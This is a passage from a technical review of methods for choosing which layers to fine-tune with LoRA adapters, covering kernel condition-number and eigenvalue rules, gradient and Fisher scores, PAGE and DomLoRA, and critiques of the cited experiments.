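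When η is below 1, the theorem holds but cannot be used to rank layers. In that case ρ is at most 1 + η, and (1 + η)(1 − η)² is never more than 1, so the lower limit in Theorem 7 is at most 1/c and the upper limit is at least c. By the same reasoning, the interval in Corollary 1 runs at least from 1/c² to c². Both intervals always contain 1, the value for equal errors, so the corollary can never be used to show that one candidate is better than another. The intervals are also very wide. With adapters on the first layer's query and value projections, the condition number on SST-2 was 5,195. For that base kernel, the corollary's upper limit on the ratio of two candidates' training errors is at least 700 trillion.

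The theorem doesn't settle which direction is better, either. Theorem 5, the bound on training error from the largest and smallest eigenvalues, gives

√(R_new/R_old) ≤ (λ_1(K) + σ)/(λ_n(K + S) + σ) ≤ c

The second step holds because adding S cannot lower the smallest eigenvalue. When η is below 1, ρ lies between 1 and 1/(1 − η), so c is at most aρ and also at most a/ρ. The second limit is as valid as the first, but it falls as ρ rises and would favour the opposite layers. Both limits hold because the constant a is so large.

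A bound that needs no condition on η is

1/(cρ) ≤ √(R_new/R_old) ≤ c

Here a larger ratio only lowers the lower limit, so training error can fall further, but whether it does depends on the labels.

### Direct tests of the rule

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues tested the eigenvalue ratio on RoBERTa-base. They started with an adapter on the first layer's key projection, added various other layers, and plotted the logarithms of the training-error ratio and the eigenvalue ratio side by side. They report that the two followed each other closely in most cases. They number the layers from 0 to 11, so {0, 7} means the first and eighth layers. On CoLA, {0, 7} ranked best by eigenvalue ratio and also had the lowest training error. On SST-2, {0, 5, 11} ranked best on both measures.

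The SST-2 result is odd because the discussion of the same experiment also mentions {0, 11}. If the examples and initial weights stay the same, adding layer 5 to that pair cannot lower the top eigenvalue, so {0, 5, 11} could at best match {0, 11}.

The close match between the curves is also hard to interpret. The eigenvalue ratio is never below 1 when the base kernel stays fixed, so if the error ratio followed it closely, adding layers would generally leave training error unchanged or make it worse. That can happen in real training, but it would be a reason to add no layers. The comparison covers only training error, so it doesn't show whether the rule finds layers that do well on new examples.

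### The condition-number experiments

For a larger set of results, Rahimi Afzal and colleagues computed the regularised condition number of the chosen layers' kernel before training, using 32 examples and σ = 0.0001. They then trained rank-8 LoRA adapters for ten passes through the data, using AdamW, cross-entropy and the selective pull towards the pretrained weights. Q, K and V are the query, key and value projections.

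| Dataset | Layers | Modules | Condition number | Training loss | Evaluation loss | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 0 | Q, V | 11,618 | 0.5271 | 0.5265 | 73.15 |
| CoLA | 0, 11 | Q, V | 9,490 | 0.5174 | 0.5293 | 73.15 |
| CoLA | 0, 5, 11 | Q, V | 7,503 | 0.5093 | 0.5272 | 73.44 |
| CoLA | 0, 5, 11 | K | 2,320 | 0.5128 | 0.5357 | 73.25 |
| SST-2 | 0 | Q, V | 5,195 | 0.4794 | 0.3871 | 83.48 |
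| SST-2 | 0, 11 | Q, V | 6,413 | 0.4677 | 0.3916 | 82.79 |
| SST-2 | 0, 5, 11 | Q, V | 6,792 | 0.5078 | 0.3913 | 82.68 |
| SST-2 | 0, 5, 11 | K | 451 | 0.4717 | 0.3893 | 83.60 |
| Yelp | 0 | Q, V | 274 | 0.2900 | 0.2597 | 88.20 |
| Yelp | 0, 11 | Q, V | 4,167 | 0.2882 | 0.2596 | 88.24 |
| Yelp | 0, 5, 11 | Q, V | 1,336 | 0.2885 | 0.2596 | 88.21 |
| Yelp | 0, 5, 11 | K | 39 | 0.2865 | 0.2596 | 88.23 |
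| IMDb | 0 | Q, V | 179 | 0.3512 | 0.2702 | 89.56 |
| IMDb | 0, 11 | Q, V | 5,899 | 0.3597 | 0.2717 | 89.50 |
| IMDb | 0, 5, 11 | Q, V | 1,277 | 0.3709 | 0.2727 | 89.49 |
| IMDb | 0, 5, 11 | K | 10 | 0.3642 | 0.2719 | 89.49 |

These figures are relevant to two different claims. The first is that the condition number predicts which dataset will be easier for a given trainable set, and the second is that it predicts which trainable set will work best on a given dataset.

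The evidence for the first claim is strong, though it comes from only four datasets. For adapters on the query and value projections of layers 0 and 11, the condition number is highest on CoLA, followed by SST-2, IMDb and Yelp, and both losses fall in the same order. Accuracy rises in that order, except that it is higher on IMDb than on Yelp. For each of the other three trainable sets, accuracy always rises as the condition number falls, and the losses fall with the condition number except for a swap between IMDb and Yelp. The 2025 extended abstract *Explaining and Predicting Fine-Tuning in Large Models via Linearization* calls the condition number a "reliable predictor" of performance. But CoLA and SST-2 consist of single sentences or short phrases, while Yelp and IMDb contain whole reviews, so the condition number may partly reflect text length.

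Smaller tests on two language models that generate text, GPT-2 and OPT-125M, also compared datasets only, with adapters on the key projections of layers 0, 5 and 11:

| Model | Dataset | Condition number | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | CoLA | 83 | 71.0 |
| GPT-2 | IMDb | 36 | 87.4 |
| GPT-2 | Yelp | 35 | 87.6 |
| OPT-125M | SST-2 | 910 | 64.8 |
| OPT-125M | CoLA | 720 | 69.1 |
| OPT-125M | Yelp | 310 | 82.1 |
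| OPT-125M | IMDb | 210 | 70.0 |

For OPT-125M, IMDb has the lowest condition number, but its accuracy is 12 points lower than Yelp's. The accuracy on CoLA is 69.1%, the same as a model would get by labelling every sentence grammatical, so the model may have learned almost nothing in that run.

Only the second claim matters for choosing layers, and the evidence for it is weak. On RoBERTa, the best and worst trainable sets differ in accuracy by 0.29 points on CoLA, 0.92 on SST-2, 0.04 on Yelp and 0.07 on IMDb. The CoLA and SST-2 figures match validation sets of 1,043 and 872 sentences, so those differences amount to three sentences and eight sentences. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues give a single accuracy for each setting, with no spread over repeated runs, and chance could easily produce differences this small.

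Ranking the adapter sets by condition number also only partly matches their ranking by accuracy. Adapters on the key projections have the lowest condition number on every dataset, but the highest accuracy only on SST-2. Among the three sets with query and value adapters, the one with the lowest condition number has the highest accuracy on CoLA, SST-2 and IMDb, but on Yelp accuracy rises with condition number. Accuracy in these runs was also well below what the model can reach. RoBERTa scored about 83% on SST-2 here, compared with 92% to 93% in most of the team's experiments on pull strength.

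### Why the layer sets look so similar

The differences may be small partly because every layer set also trains the classification head, which seems to hold most of the trained weights. In the timing figures, Rahimi Afzal and colleagues trained 628,000 weights with adapters on the key projections of layers 0, 5 and 11, but computed the kernel from only 36,800. Three rank-8 adapters account for the smaller number. The remainder, about 94% of the trained weights, matches the size of RoBERTa's usual classification head, which has a hidden layer of 768 units before its output weights.

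Including the head in the base kernel could change the results. If the head's kernel is large, adding any candidate would change the top eigenvalue by only a small proportion, so all the ratios would be close to 1. The head could also lift the smallest eigenvalue away from zero, because the feature vectors of 32 reviews will rarely be linearly dependent. The condition number would then reflect more than the top eigenvalue.

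When the smallest eigenvalue is close to zero, the condition number is about 1 + λ_1/σ, so it depends almost entirely on σ and the top eigenvalue, λ_1. For the key adapter on the last layer, the top eigenvalues in the five random draws were 0.0030, 0.0035, 0.0025, 0.0024 and 0.0025. The formula gives 31, 36, 26, 25 and 26, and the reported condition numbers were 32.4, 36.9, 26.2, 25.8 and 26.9. Dividing σ by ten would make these condition numbers roughly ten times larger without changing the network or the data.

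This also undermines the explanation of why a low condition number should help. In conference slides, the team derive from Theorem 5 that a smaller condition number means lower error and better generalisation. That would follow if the smallest eigenvalue rose, but if the condition number falls only because the largest eigenvalue falls, the upper bound on training error stays the same and the lower bound rises.

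Rahimi Afzal and colleagues attribute the mixed results within datasets to the fixed σ, which may also explain the gap between the key adapters and the others. Their selection rule has the same problem because it uses one σ to compare subsets of different layers, and they leave adjusting it to future work. Giving each subset its own σ would change the ranking, so this would first require a way to set σ without training.

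The condition number also depends on which examples are drawn. The highest value in the five draws is 43% above the lowest, and Rahimi Afzal and colleagues take the results as evidence that the eigenvalues are robust to the choice of examples. The condition number is stable enough to separate CoLA from IMDb, but on SST-2, adding layer 5 to layers 0 and 11 changes it by only 6%, much less than the variation between draws. Using the same 32 examples for every layer set would remove some of this noise.

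It would not explain why the condition number falls in four of the eight steps that add a layer to the query and value sets: both steps on CoLA, and the addition of layer 5 on Yelp and IMDb. If different starting weights caused the drop on IMDb, they can change the condition number more than fourfold, which exceeds most differences between layers that an engineer would want to detect. Adding up layer kernels computed from the same starting weights would avoid this variation.

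The calculation is fast. With key adapters on layers 0, 5 and 11, Rahimi Afzal and colleagues compared the time needed to compute the kernel with the time needed for ten passes of fine-tuning:

| Dataset | Kernel (seconds) | Fine-tuning (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 33 | 187 |
| SST-2 | 63 | 794 |
| IMDb | 55 | 1,541 |
| Yelp | 245 | 46,096 |

The saving is largest on Yelp, where training takes 188 times as long as computing the kernel. On CoLA, computing a separate kernel for each of six subsets would take longer than one complete training run, which is another reason to add up layer kernels instead.

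### The largest-eigenvalue rule

*F³OCUS* (Saha, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) makes the opposite choice, preferring layers with larger top eigenvalues. It is designed for federated learning, in which clients such as hospitals train a shared model without pooling their data. Each client trains a few layers on its own data, and a central server averages the results. At the start of every round, each client scores layer l by the top eigenvalue of that layer's kernel, λ_1(S_l), divided by the sum of the top eigenvalues of all layers. The smallest-ratio paper is presented as the first analysis of layer selection through the kernel's spectrum, but Saha and colleagues published their rule in November 2024.

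Saha and colleagues start from rᵀKr, the speed score that Deshpande and colleagues used. Layer l contributes rᵀS_l r to this score, which is the sum of each eigenvalue of S_l times the squared component of the labels along the corresponding eigenvector. Saha and colleagues keep only the leading eigenvector of each layer and assume that the labels align well with it, so each layer's score is its top eigenvalue.

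In the two-review example, S_1 scores 0.8 and S_2 scores 0.2, so this rule picks S_1, while the smallest-ratio rule picks S_2. For labels of (1, −1), the assumption about alignment fails completely for S_1, which contributes nothing to the first training step. The assumption is also unnecessary, because the labels are available and using them to compute rᵀS_l r would take less work than finding an eigenvalue.

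The experiments are much larger than those on RoBERTa. Saha and colleagues trained models that combine images and text on six medical tasks, such as answering questions about scans and detecting disease in chest X-rays. In the main comparison, each client trained small adapter networks in four layers. The mean scores over the six tasks, using accuracy for three and the F1 score for the others, were:

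| Adapters trained | ViLT | LLaVA-1.5 | BLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All layers | 69.8 | 73.0 | 72.6 |
| Four random layers | 60.6 | 64.0 | 63.1 |
| Last four layers | 60.4 | 62.5 | 61.9 |
| Four layers with the largest top eigenvalues | 65.5 | 69.3 | 69.2 |
| Four layers, eigenvalues plus spreading across clients | 69.0 | 72.5 | 72.2 |

On all three models, the eigenvalue rule beat fine-tuning the last four layers by five to seven points. It also beat the best of the other selection methods, several of which use gradients, by about two points. These differences are far larger than any between layer sets on RoBERTa.

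Scores rose by another three points or more when the server adjusted the clients' choices to even out the number of clients training each layer. This gain was larger than the eigenvalue rule's lead over the best alternative. An engineer training a single model can learn less from these results, because in federated learning the shared model can gain from layers that other clients train. The comparison also left out the layers with the smallest top eigenvalues, so it does not test the two rules against each other.

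An earlier method, from *Train Faster, Perform Better* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024), also favours large eigenvalues. It recomputes the top eigenvalue of each module's kernel during training and updates only the modules where that eigenvalue exceeds a threshold. This method and the federated rule both keep measuring the kernel as it changes, whereas the smallest-ratio rule relies on the kernel at the pretrained weights.

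No one appears to have tested the smallest-ratio rule independently. Kowsher and Chen cite it as a way to guide layer selection in their review of earlier kernel theory. In *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation*, Ferry, Monod and Yano (2026) describe the choice of layers as an open question. They study a matrix built from the same two factors as a layer kernel, the input activations and the backpropagated signals, and find that it differs strongly between layers. They also find that this matrix can have zero eigenvalues without affecting the low-rank changes that LoRA makes. A layer whose smallest eigenvalue is near zero is therefore not necessarily a poor place for an adapter.

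### The condition number of the weights

*κ-LoRA* (Wang, Yong and colleagues, 2026) uses "condition number" differently, to mean the largest singular value of a pretrained weight matrix divided by its smallest. Singular values measure how much the matrix stretches vectors in different directions. The method ranks the attention matrices and the feed-forward matrices separately, then puts adapters on the half of each group with the largest condition numbers.

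The reasoning is that an update of size ε can change the matrix's output along a direction with singular value s by at most a fraction ε/s. When s is very small, even a small update can therefore make a large relative difference along that direction. But a large relative change to a tiny signal may still have little effect on the network's output, and the task's inputs may have only a small component along that direction. The tangent kernel accounts for both through the activations and the backpropagated signals.

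*κ-LoRA* reports the same accuracy as standard LoRA, with half the trainable weights and 16.2% less training time on average. The ranking uses only the pretrained weights, so it selects the same matrices for every task.

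## Choosing layers by the size of their gradients

Ranking layers by the size of their loss gradients takes only a few backward passes and, unlike the eigenvalue rules, it uses the labels. For squared loss, the link with the tangent kernel is exact. Let r_i be the current residual, or error, on review i. With half the sum of squared errors as the loss, the gradient for layer l is, apart from its sign, the sum of the vectors r_i g_l(x_i). Its squared length is

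‖Σ_i r_i g_l(x_i)‖² = Σ_i Σ_j r_i r_j g_l(x_i) · g_l(x_j) = rᵀS_l r

This is layer l's contribution to the speed score rᵀKr. A layer with a large gradient would reduce the loss quickly in the first small step of plain gradient descent.

Many methods instead compute a separate gradient for each example and average the squared lengths. Example i then contributes r_i² S_l(x_i, x_i), so the score is the trace of the layer kernel with each diagonal entry weighted by the squared error. This leaves out the off-diagonal entries, which show whether the examples pull the weights in the same direction. In the two-review example, the sums over both reviews are:

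| Candidate | Whole-sample gradient, errors (1, 1) | Whole-sample gradient, errors (1, −1) | Per-example gradients, either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| S_1 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| S_2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The whole-sample gradient selects S_1 when both reviews are favourable and S_2 when one is hostile. The per-example score selects S_1 in both cases, because it depends on the size of the errors but not their signs.

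For a batch of b examples drawn at random, the expected squared norm of the mean gradient is 1/b times the average per-example score plus (1 − 1/b) times the squared norm of the mean gradient over all the data, so it lies between the two. Two methods that both use "the gradient norm" can therefore rank layers differently because their batch sizes differ.

Each of these scores reduces a layer's kernel to one number, so it doesn't show which eigenvectors the layer strengthens. The scores also don't measure overlap between layers. Two layers with identical kernels would score equally well, though adding the second would only double the learning speed.

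### The main scores

The plain gradient norm is the simplest choice. In *Efficient Layer-wise LLM Fine-tuning for Revision Intention Prediction*, Liu and Litman (2025) train the layers whose norm exceeds a threshold. They argue that these layers reduce the loss fastest and may carry more information about the task. The first claim follows from the formula above, but the second is a hypothesis. In *Intention-Adaptive LLM Fine-Tuning for Text Revision Generation*, Liu and Litman (2026) repeat the measurement at every step while a model learns to classify why a writer revised a text. They then train the most frequently selected layers to teach the model to write revisions.

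*GRASS* (2026) scores each layer by dividing its gradient norm by its number of weights and averaging the result over training steps. The paper describes the score as a relative ranking of short-term effects on the loss, a description that also fits the other criteria based on gradient size.

Fisher scores measure how sensitive the model's predicted probabilities are to changes in its weights. If F is the Fisher information matrix, a small weight change δ shifts the predictions by a KL divergence of about ½δᵀFδ. The full matrix is too large to compute, so *Where to Adapt Matters* (2026) estimates only its diagonal. The usual estimate is the empirical Fisher score, which is the average squared gradient of the log-likelihood. It uses the observed labels, whereas the exact definition averages over labels drawn from the model's own predictions. The empirical score therefore depends on the model's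 errors as well as the layer's sensitivity, and an example that the model already gets right with near certainty adds almost nothing to it.

A high Fisher score can mean that small changes to the layer alter the model's behaviour on the new task a lot, but those changes may also disturb its earlier abilities.

### Relative gradient norm and signal-to-noise ratio

Lee and colleagues tested two gradient rules in 2022 on image networks that had to adapt to a changed data distribution. They scored each tensor, meaning a weight matrix or a bias vector, separately. The relative gradient norm is

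RGN = ‖g‖/‖θ‖

where g is the tensor's loss gradient and θ its current weights. Their rule, Auto-RGN, rescales these values to between 0 and 1 in every pass through the data and multiplies the learning rate by them. It gives layers different learning rates, so it is a softer choice than freezing some and training the rest.

The other score is a signal-to-noise ratio. For each weight, it divides the square of the mean gradient over the inputs by the gradient's variance over the inputs, then averages the results over the weights. (The printed formula takes the mean and variance over the weights for a single input, which doesn't match the description of noise across inputs.) Multiplying all of a layer's gradients by a constant leaves the ratio unchanged, so it measures how much the gradients agree across inputs, regardless of their size. Auto-SNR freezes every tensor whose ratio falls below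 a threshold, which has to be tuned.

Lee and colleagues compared both rules with full fine-tuning and with the best single block of layers, which they found by training each block separately and checking it on held-out data. The accuracies were:

| Task | Full fine-tuning | Auto-SNR | Auto-RGN | Best block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-C (corrupted images) | 79.9 | 80.9 | 81.4 | 82.8 |
| ImageNet-C (corrupted images) | 50.7 | 49.9 | 51.2 | 51.6 |
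| Living-17 (new subtypes of each class) | 92.8 | 93.5 | 93.5 | 93.2 |
| Entity-30 (new subtypes of each class) | 79.3 | 77.3 | 80.6 | 81.2 |
| CIFAR-Flip (reversed labels) | 85.9 | 17.3 | 87.7 | 93.8 |
| Waterbirds (misleading backgrounds) | 88.0 | 86.3 | 88.0 | 89.9 |
| CelebA (hair colour linked to gender) | 82.2 | 78.5 | 82.2 | 86.2 |

Auto-RGN matched or beat full fine-tuning on all seven tasks and needed only one training run. Its average gain over full fine-tuning was 0.8 points, somewhat less than a third of the 2.8 points gained by fine-tuning only the best block. Auto-SNR did worse than full fine-tuning on five tasks and failed on CIFAR-Flip, probably because it froze layers that had to change.

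Auto-RGN did better in a test where Lee and colleagues added noise to one known block of a trained network. The rule gave the damaged block the highest learning rates and reached 92.0% to 92.8% accuracy across the four positions of the noise, compared with 87.8% to 92.0% for full fine-tuning. Real tasks differ from this test because they rarely have a fault in just one place.

### What to divide by

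Like the layer kernel, a module's squared gradient norm grows in proportion to its number of weights, so dividing by that number removes the effect of size. *GRASS* instead divides the unsquared norm by the number of weights. This overcorrects, because the unsquared norm grows only with the square root of that number. If two modules of different sizes had equal activations and signals, the smaller one would always score higher.

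Transformer layers usually all have the same number of weights, so neither division changes which layer ranks first. The choice matters when comparing modules of different sizes, or the parts of a convolutional network. Pasichnyk (2026), in *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule*, measured gradient norms in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes, using only the 452 test images that the network got wrong. Adding the standard weight counts for this network gives three different rankings:

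| Part of the network | Weights | Gradient norm | Rank by norm | Rank by root mean square per weight | Rank by norm ÷ number of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 3 | 2,099,712 | 10.56 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| First convolution | 1,728 | 9.14 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Stage 2 | 525,568 | 8.58 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Stage 1 | 147,968 | 7.43 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Stage 4 | 8,393,728 | 7.38 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| First normalisation | 128 | 4.99 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
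| Output layer | 5,130 | 0.86 | 7 | 4 | 3 |

The last column simply lists the parts from smallest to largest.

Pasichnyk then retrained every combination of three of the seven parts, 35 in all. The three parts with the largest gradient norms ranked 11th, correcting a net seven errors, which is no better than a random choice (p = 0.31). The best combination was the first convolution, the first normalisation and stage 3, which corrected a net 18 errors. Combinations that included stage 3, which had the largest gradient, corrected 6.2 errors on average, while those without it added 1.4. The three worst combinations all included stage 4 and added between 13 and 20 errors. Pasichnyk concludes that gradient size is better for finding layers to avoid than for finding the best ones to train.

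Accuracy changed by only about 0.2 percentage points in either direction. One combination corrected 22 errors in an earlier run but only nine in this one, so some of the ranking may be noise. The experiment also repaired a trained network rather than adapting it to a new task. Still, it is unusual in comparing a selection rule with every alternative of the same size.

Dividing by the weight norm, as Auto-RGN does, can also make the scores more sensitive to rescaling that leaves the network's outputs unchanged. For example, doubling the weights of a transformer's value projection and halving those of its output projection doesn't change the outputs, but it halves the value projection's gradient and doubles the output projection's. The ratio between their gradient norms changes by a factor of 4, and the ratio between their relative gradient norms by a factor of 16. Plain gradient descent would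 train the two versions differently, so the scores do reflect how training will begin, but they don't measure what each module could contribute, which is the same in both versions.

### PAGE and a single adapter

For LoRA, the adapter's initial kernel determines what to divide by. Zhang and colleagues call their score projected adapter gradient energy, or PAGE. For a module with d_in inputs, it is

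PAGE = (s²r/3d_in) × (1/N) Σ_i ‖G_i‖²

where G_i is the gradient of the loss on example i with respect to the full weight matrix, N is the number of examples, r is the adapter's rank and s is its scale α/r. The average of ‖G_i‖² is the trace of the module's empirical Fisher matrix, a sum over weights rather than an average. The factor in front comes from the expected LoRA kernel, as derived earlier. If every adapter has the same rank and scale, only the Fisher trace and d_in affect the ranking.

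The probe used 32 examples and took 80 to 120 seconds on one H100 processor. In both models that Zhang and colleagues studied, a feed-forward down-projection near the input scored highest. It was in layer 6 of Qwen3-8B and layer 1 of LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, counting from 0. The same modules came first in five random draws of 32 examples, and on instruction, mathematics and programming data. In Qwen3-8B the top module scored about ten times as high as the next. The lead was smaller in LLaMA, where a value projection reached 0.58 of the top score.

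The same module also ranked first at all seven checkpoints during training, although the scores fell as the errors shrank. *Fisher-Guided Progressive Parameter Selection for Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar result for the image model DINOv2, whose layers changed little in their order by Fisher score during training. A stable order makes an initial measurement more useful, but it can't show when a layer has finished learning.

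Zhang and colleagues also measured the two causes of the peak, a concentrated input and a strong error signal. One input channel of the leading module carries 92% of the squared input activations in Qwen3-8B and 93% in LLaMA, and the same channel carries 91% and 97% of the squared gradient. The error signal is also much stronger in layers near the model's input. Both factors are necessary for the peak, as two other layers of Qwen3-8B show. The last layer's down-projection has an even larger top channel than layer 6, but its error signal is about 600 times weaker and its PAGE is 38 times lower. Layer 0 has the strongest error signal, but its top channel has 274 times less energy than layer 6's, and its PAGE is 335 times lower. It remains unexplained why the large channel appears in layer 6 of Qwen3-8B but in layer 1 of LLaMA.

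A peak like this is narrow in kernel terms. If one channel supplies nearly all the input, the first update mainly changes one column of the matrix. In LLaMA, that column holds 4,096 of the module's about 59 million weights. The score indicates how strongly the adapter can act at first, but gives little information about how many different patterns it can learn.

Zhang and colleagues nevertheless train a single adapter at the peak, a method they call DomLoRA. It has 1.2 million trainable weights in LLaMA, compared with 168 million for LoRA on every attention and feed-forward matrix, or about 0.7%. After training on 100,000 general instruction examples, the scores averaged over three runs were:

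| Benchmark | Untuned LLaMA | LoRA everywhere | DomLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 64.2 | 63.4 | 63.4 |
| TyDiQA (multilingual questions) | 48.5 | 52.3 | 49.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 75.8 | 76.5 | 75.6 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 50.4 | 41.2 | 55.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 85.3 | 77.9 | 84.9 |
| LogiQA (logical reasoning) | 41.9 | 38.2 | 41.2 |
| Average | 61.0 | 58.2 | 61.8 |

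LoRA everywhere scored lower on average than the untuned model. It beat DomLoRA on TyDiQA, where training helped most, and on CommonsenseQA. TruthfulQA alone accounts for about two thirds of DomLoRA's overall lead. The single adapter's main advantage here is that it reduced performance less. On Qwen3-8B the pattern was similar but weaker, with averages of 67.7 for the untuned model, 67.4 for LoRA everywhere and 68.6 for DomLoRA.

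The results on specialised data are better evidence that one adapter can also learn. After training on mathematics or programming, DomLoRA improved on the untuned model about as much as LoRA everywhere did. It scored 48.2 on MATH-500 and 65.9 on the programming test HumanEval, compared with 48.4 and 65.9 for LoRA everywhere and 43.2 and 56.7 for the untuned model. On GSM8K and the conversation test MT-Bench, DomLoRA stayed slightly above the untuned model, while LoRA everywhere fell below it. These comparisons appear to rest on one run each.

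### Was LoRA everywhere tuned as well?

Zhang and colleagues trained both LoRA everywhere and DomLoRA at a learning rate of 0.00002, but they report trying other rates only for DomLoRA. A rate ten times higher lowered DomLoRA's average on eight benchmarks from 62.8 to 56.4, and one four times lower gave 61.6. The shared rate was therefore the best of the three for DomLoRA, but we don't know whether it was a good one for LoRA everywhere.

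The same learning rate can also produce different amounts of training. In Qwen3-8B, the leading module receives about a sixth of the total PAGE, so adapters on every module together start with about six times as much gradient energy as the single adapter. A lower rate or an earlier stop might have prevented much of the damage. A fair comparison would tune the rate for each placement and report both the gain on the new task and the decline on other tasks.

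The same concern applies to the experiment comparing adapter positions. Zhang and colleagues placed single adapters at five modules in LLaMA, and also tried all attention modules and all feed-forward modules. The untuned average below comes from their scores on the same seven benchmarks.

| Placement | PAGE, relative to the peak | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Down-projection, layer 1 | 1.00 | 63.0 |
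| Value projection, layer 0 | 0.58 | 61.0 |
| Value projection, layer 1 | 0.52 | 59.6 |
| Value projection, layer 9 | 0.11 | 57.4 |
| Output projection, layer 11 | 0.11 | 55.8 |
| All attention modules | – | 60.2 |
| All feed-forward modules | – | 60.1 |
| No training | – | 60.0 |

Scores fall as PAGE falls, which supports the method. But the two adapters with the lowest PAGE did worse than no training. Adam updates the weights even in modules with small gradients, perhaps in directions that don't suit the task. This would also fit Pasichnyk's finding that low-gradient layers are risky to retrain.

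The experiment doesn't separate gradient size from position, because the low-scoring modules are also deeper and of a different type. Training adapters at a few other down-projections near the input would test the effect of gradient size more directly.

DomLoRA speeds up training less than its parameter count suggests. Training took 2 hours 48 minutes on average, compared with 4 hours 29 minutes for LoRA applied everywhere. Backpropagation still has to reach layer 6 or layer 1, so the saving comes mostly from leaving out the other adapters.

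Zuo and colleagues give a reason to doubt that the best layers are the same for every task. They trained LoRA on the attention projections of a 24-layer Qwen2.5 model, using four datasets, and measured how much each layer contributed to the adapted model's predictions. The seven most important layers for one dataset overlapped by 39.5% on average with those for another, or about four shared layers out of seven. Random sets of seven would share about two. Only layers 0 to 2 were in the top seven for all four datasets. These results are compatible with a stable peak near the input but suggest that a longer list of layers should depend on the task.

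### Aletheia

*Aletheia* (Saket, 2026) uses gradients to choose which half of the layers to train. It first sums each layer's unsquared gradient norms over five batches of training data, then puts LoRA adapters in the half with the largest sums. Across ten models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, and three runs for each, training was on average 23.1% faster than with adapters in every layer, with a range of 15.8% to 27.8%.

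Saket attributes the speed-up to leaving adapters out of some layers, so almost any half of the layers should give a similar speed-up. The published comparison doesn't include a random half or every second layer as a baseline, so it doesn't show what choosing layers by gradient size adds.

The effect on general knowledge was small and mixed. On a 200-question sample of MMLU, Aletheia scored 0.1 points higher than standard LoRA on average across the ten models. The worst result was on Qwen2.5-7B, where standard LoRA raised the score by 1.3 points and Aletheia lowered it by 0.8. Saket reports a maximum extra forgetting of 1.8 points, but that figure is for TinyLlama, where Aletheia did better than standard LoRA. Three of the ten models, including Llama-3.1-70B, scored below 25% before training. Guessing among four options gives 25% on average, so their results can't show whether training damaged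 their knowledge.

The loss on held-out instruction data gives a clearer picture. Saket trained Aletheia for 250 steps instead of 200, to use the time it had saved:

| Model | Evaluation loss, all layers | Evaluation loss, Aletheia |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.311 | 0.368 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.309 | 0.354 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.648 | 0.716 |

Aletheia's loss was 10% to 18% higher, even with roughly equal training time. Saket treats the similar benchmark scores as more important in practice, but those benchmarks mostly test abilities the model had before fine-tuning. These results favour training every layer if the goal is the best fit to the new data.

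### Large gradients with little to gain

A gradient can be large because a layer's activations are large. Suppose a model's errors on two reviews are 1 and −0.8, and two candidate layers have one weight each. The gradient of the output with respect to the first layer's weight is 10 on both reviews, so changing that weight can only move both outputs in the same direction. For the second layer, the gradients are 1 and −1, so changing its weight moves the outputs in opposite directions.

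| Quantity | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Squared norm of the whole-sample gradient | 4 | 3.24 |
| Sum of squared per-example gradients | 164 | 1.64 |
| Largest possible reduction in squared error | 0.02 | 1.62 |

The total squared error is 1.64, so the second layer can remove almost all of it and the first layer about 1%. Both gradient scores are still higher for the first layer, the per-example score by a factor of 100. The large activations also make the first layer's optimal step very small, because a larger one would overshoot.

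Xu and colleagues correct for this by dividing the gradient by the size of the layer's activations. In the example, dividing each squared whole-sample gradient by the squared length of the layer's output gradients gives exactly the achievable reductions. They warn that the corrected score is still insufficient, because early layers often score highly but are harder to optimise.

Gradient scores can also depend on which examples the probe uses. *AdaBet* (2025) examines a Fisher score computed from activations, and finds that the selected layers change with the random seed, the batch and the number of backward passes before the measurement. The result favours the paper's own method, which needs no gradients. The contrast with PAGE probably comes from how the scores are distributed. A module that scores ten times higher than the next will stay first when the sample changes, but layers near the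 middle of a smooth ranking may move between the top and bottom halves. Even in LLaMA, where the same module always came first, the second place changed in one of the five draws.

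## Why the best single layers need not form the best set

Gradient scores rate each layer on its own, so they can select two layers that correct the same error. In February 2026, Xu and colleagues set out a theory of layer placement that accounts for such overlap. It compares the drop in loss from training a set of layers with the sum of the drops that training each layer alone could produce.

### The gain from a set of layers

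Close to the pretrained weights, the loss is approximately a quadratic function of the weight change δ:

loss(δ) ≈ loss(0) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here g is the gradient of the loss, not of the output, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures curvature. Training a set of layers A means that only those layers' entries of δ can change. Let g_A and H_A be the parts of g and H that belong to A. The derivative g_A + H_Aδ_A is zero at δ_A = −H_A⁻¹g_A, where the loss has fallen by

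gain(A) = ½ g_Aᵀ H_A⁻¹ g_A

We have to extract H_A from H before inverting it, because inverting all of H would let the frozen layers adjust too.

For a single layer in the linearised model with squared loss, H_A is the feature covariance C_l. The features are the layer's output gradients g_l(x), and C_l is the average of g_l(x)g_l(x)ᵀ over the examples. The gain is then ½ g_lᵀC_l⁻¹g_l, where the squared gradient in each direction is divided by the strength of the features in that direction.

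The pretrained model has an error on each review, and the layer can correct only the part of these errors that its features can express. That part is the projection of the errors onto the features, and its mean square is g_lᵀC_l⁻¹g_l, which is twice the gain. Xu and colleagues call this quantity the projected residual norm, although the formula in their theorem gives the square of that norm.

### Correctable errors that are hard to reach

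A layer may be able to correct an error in principle but need a very large weight change to do it. Let λ_i be the eigenvalues of C_l, and c_i the component of the gradient along the i-th eigenvector. (Over n training examples, the nonzero λ_i are the eigenvalues of the layer kernel divided by n.) The gain is ½ Σ_i c_i²/λ_i, and reaching it takes a weight change of size |c_i|/λ_i along each eigenvector. The following two directions offer the same gain:

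| | Strong direction | Weak direction |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue | 1 | 0.01 |
| Gradient | 1 | 0.1 |
| Available gain | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weight change needed | 1 | 10 |
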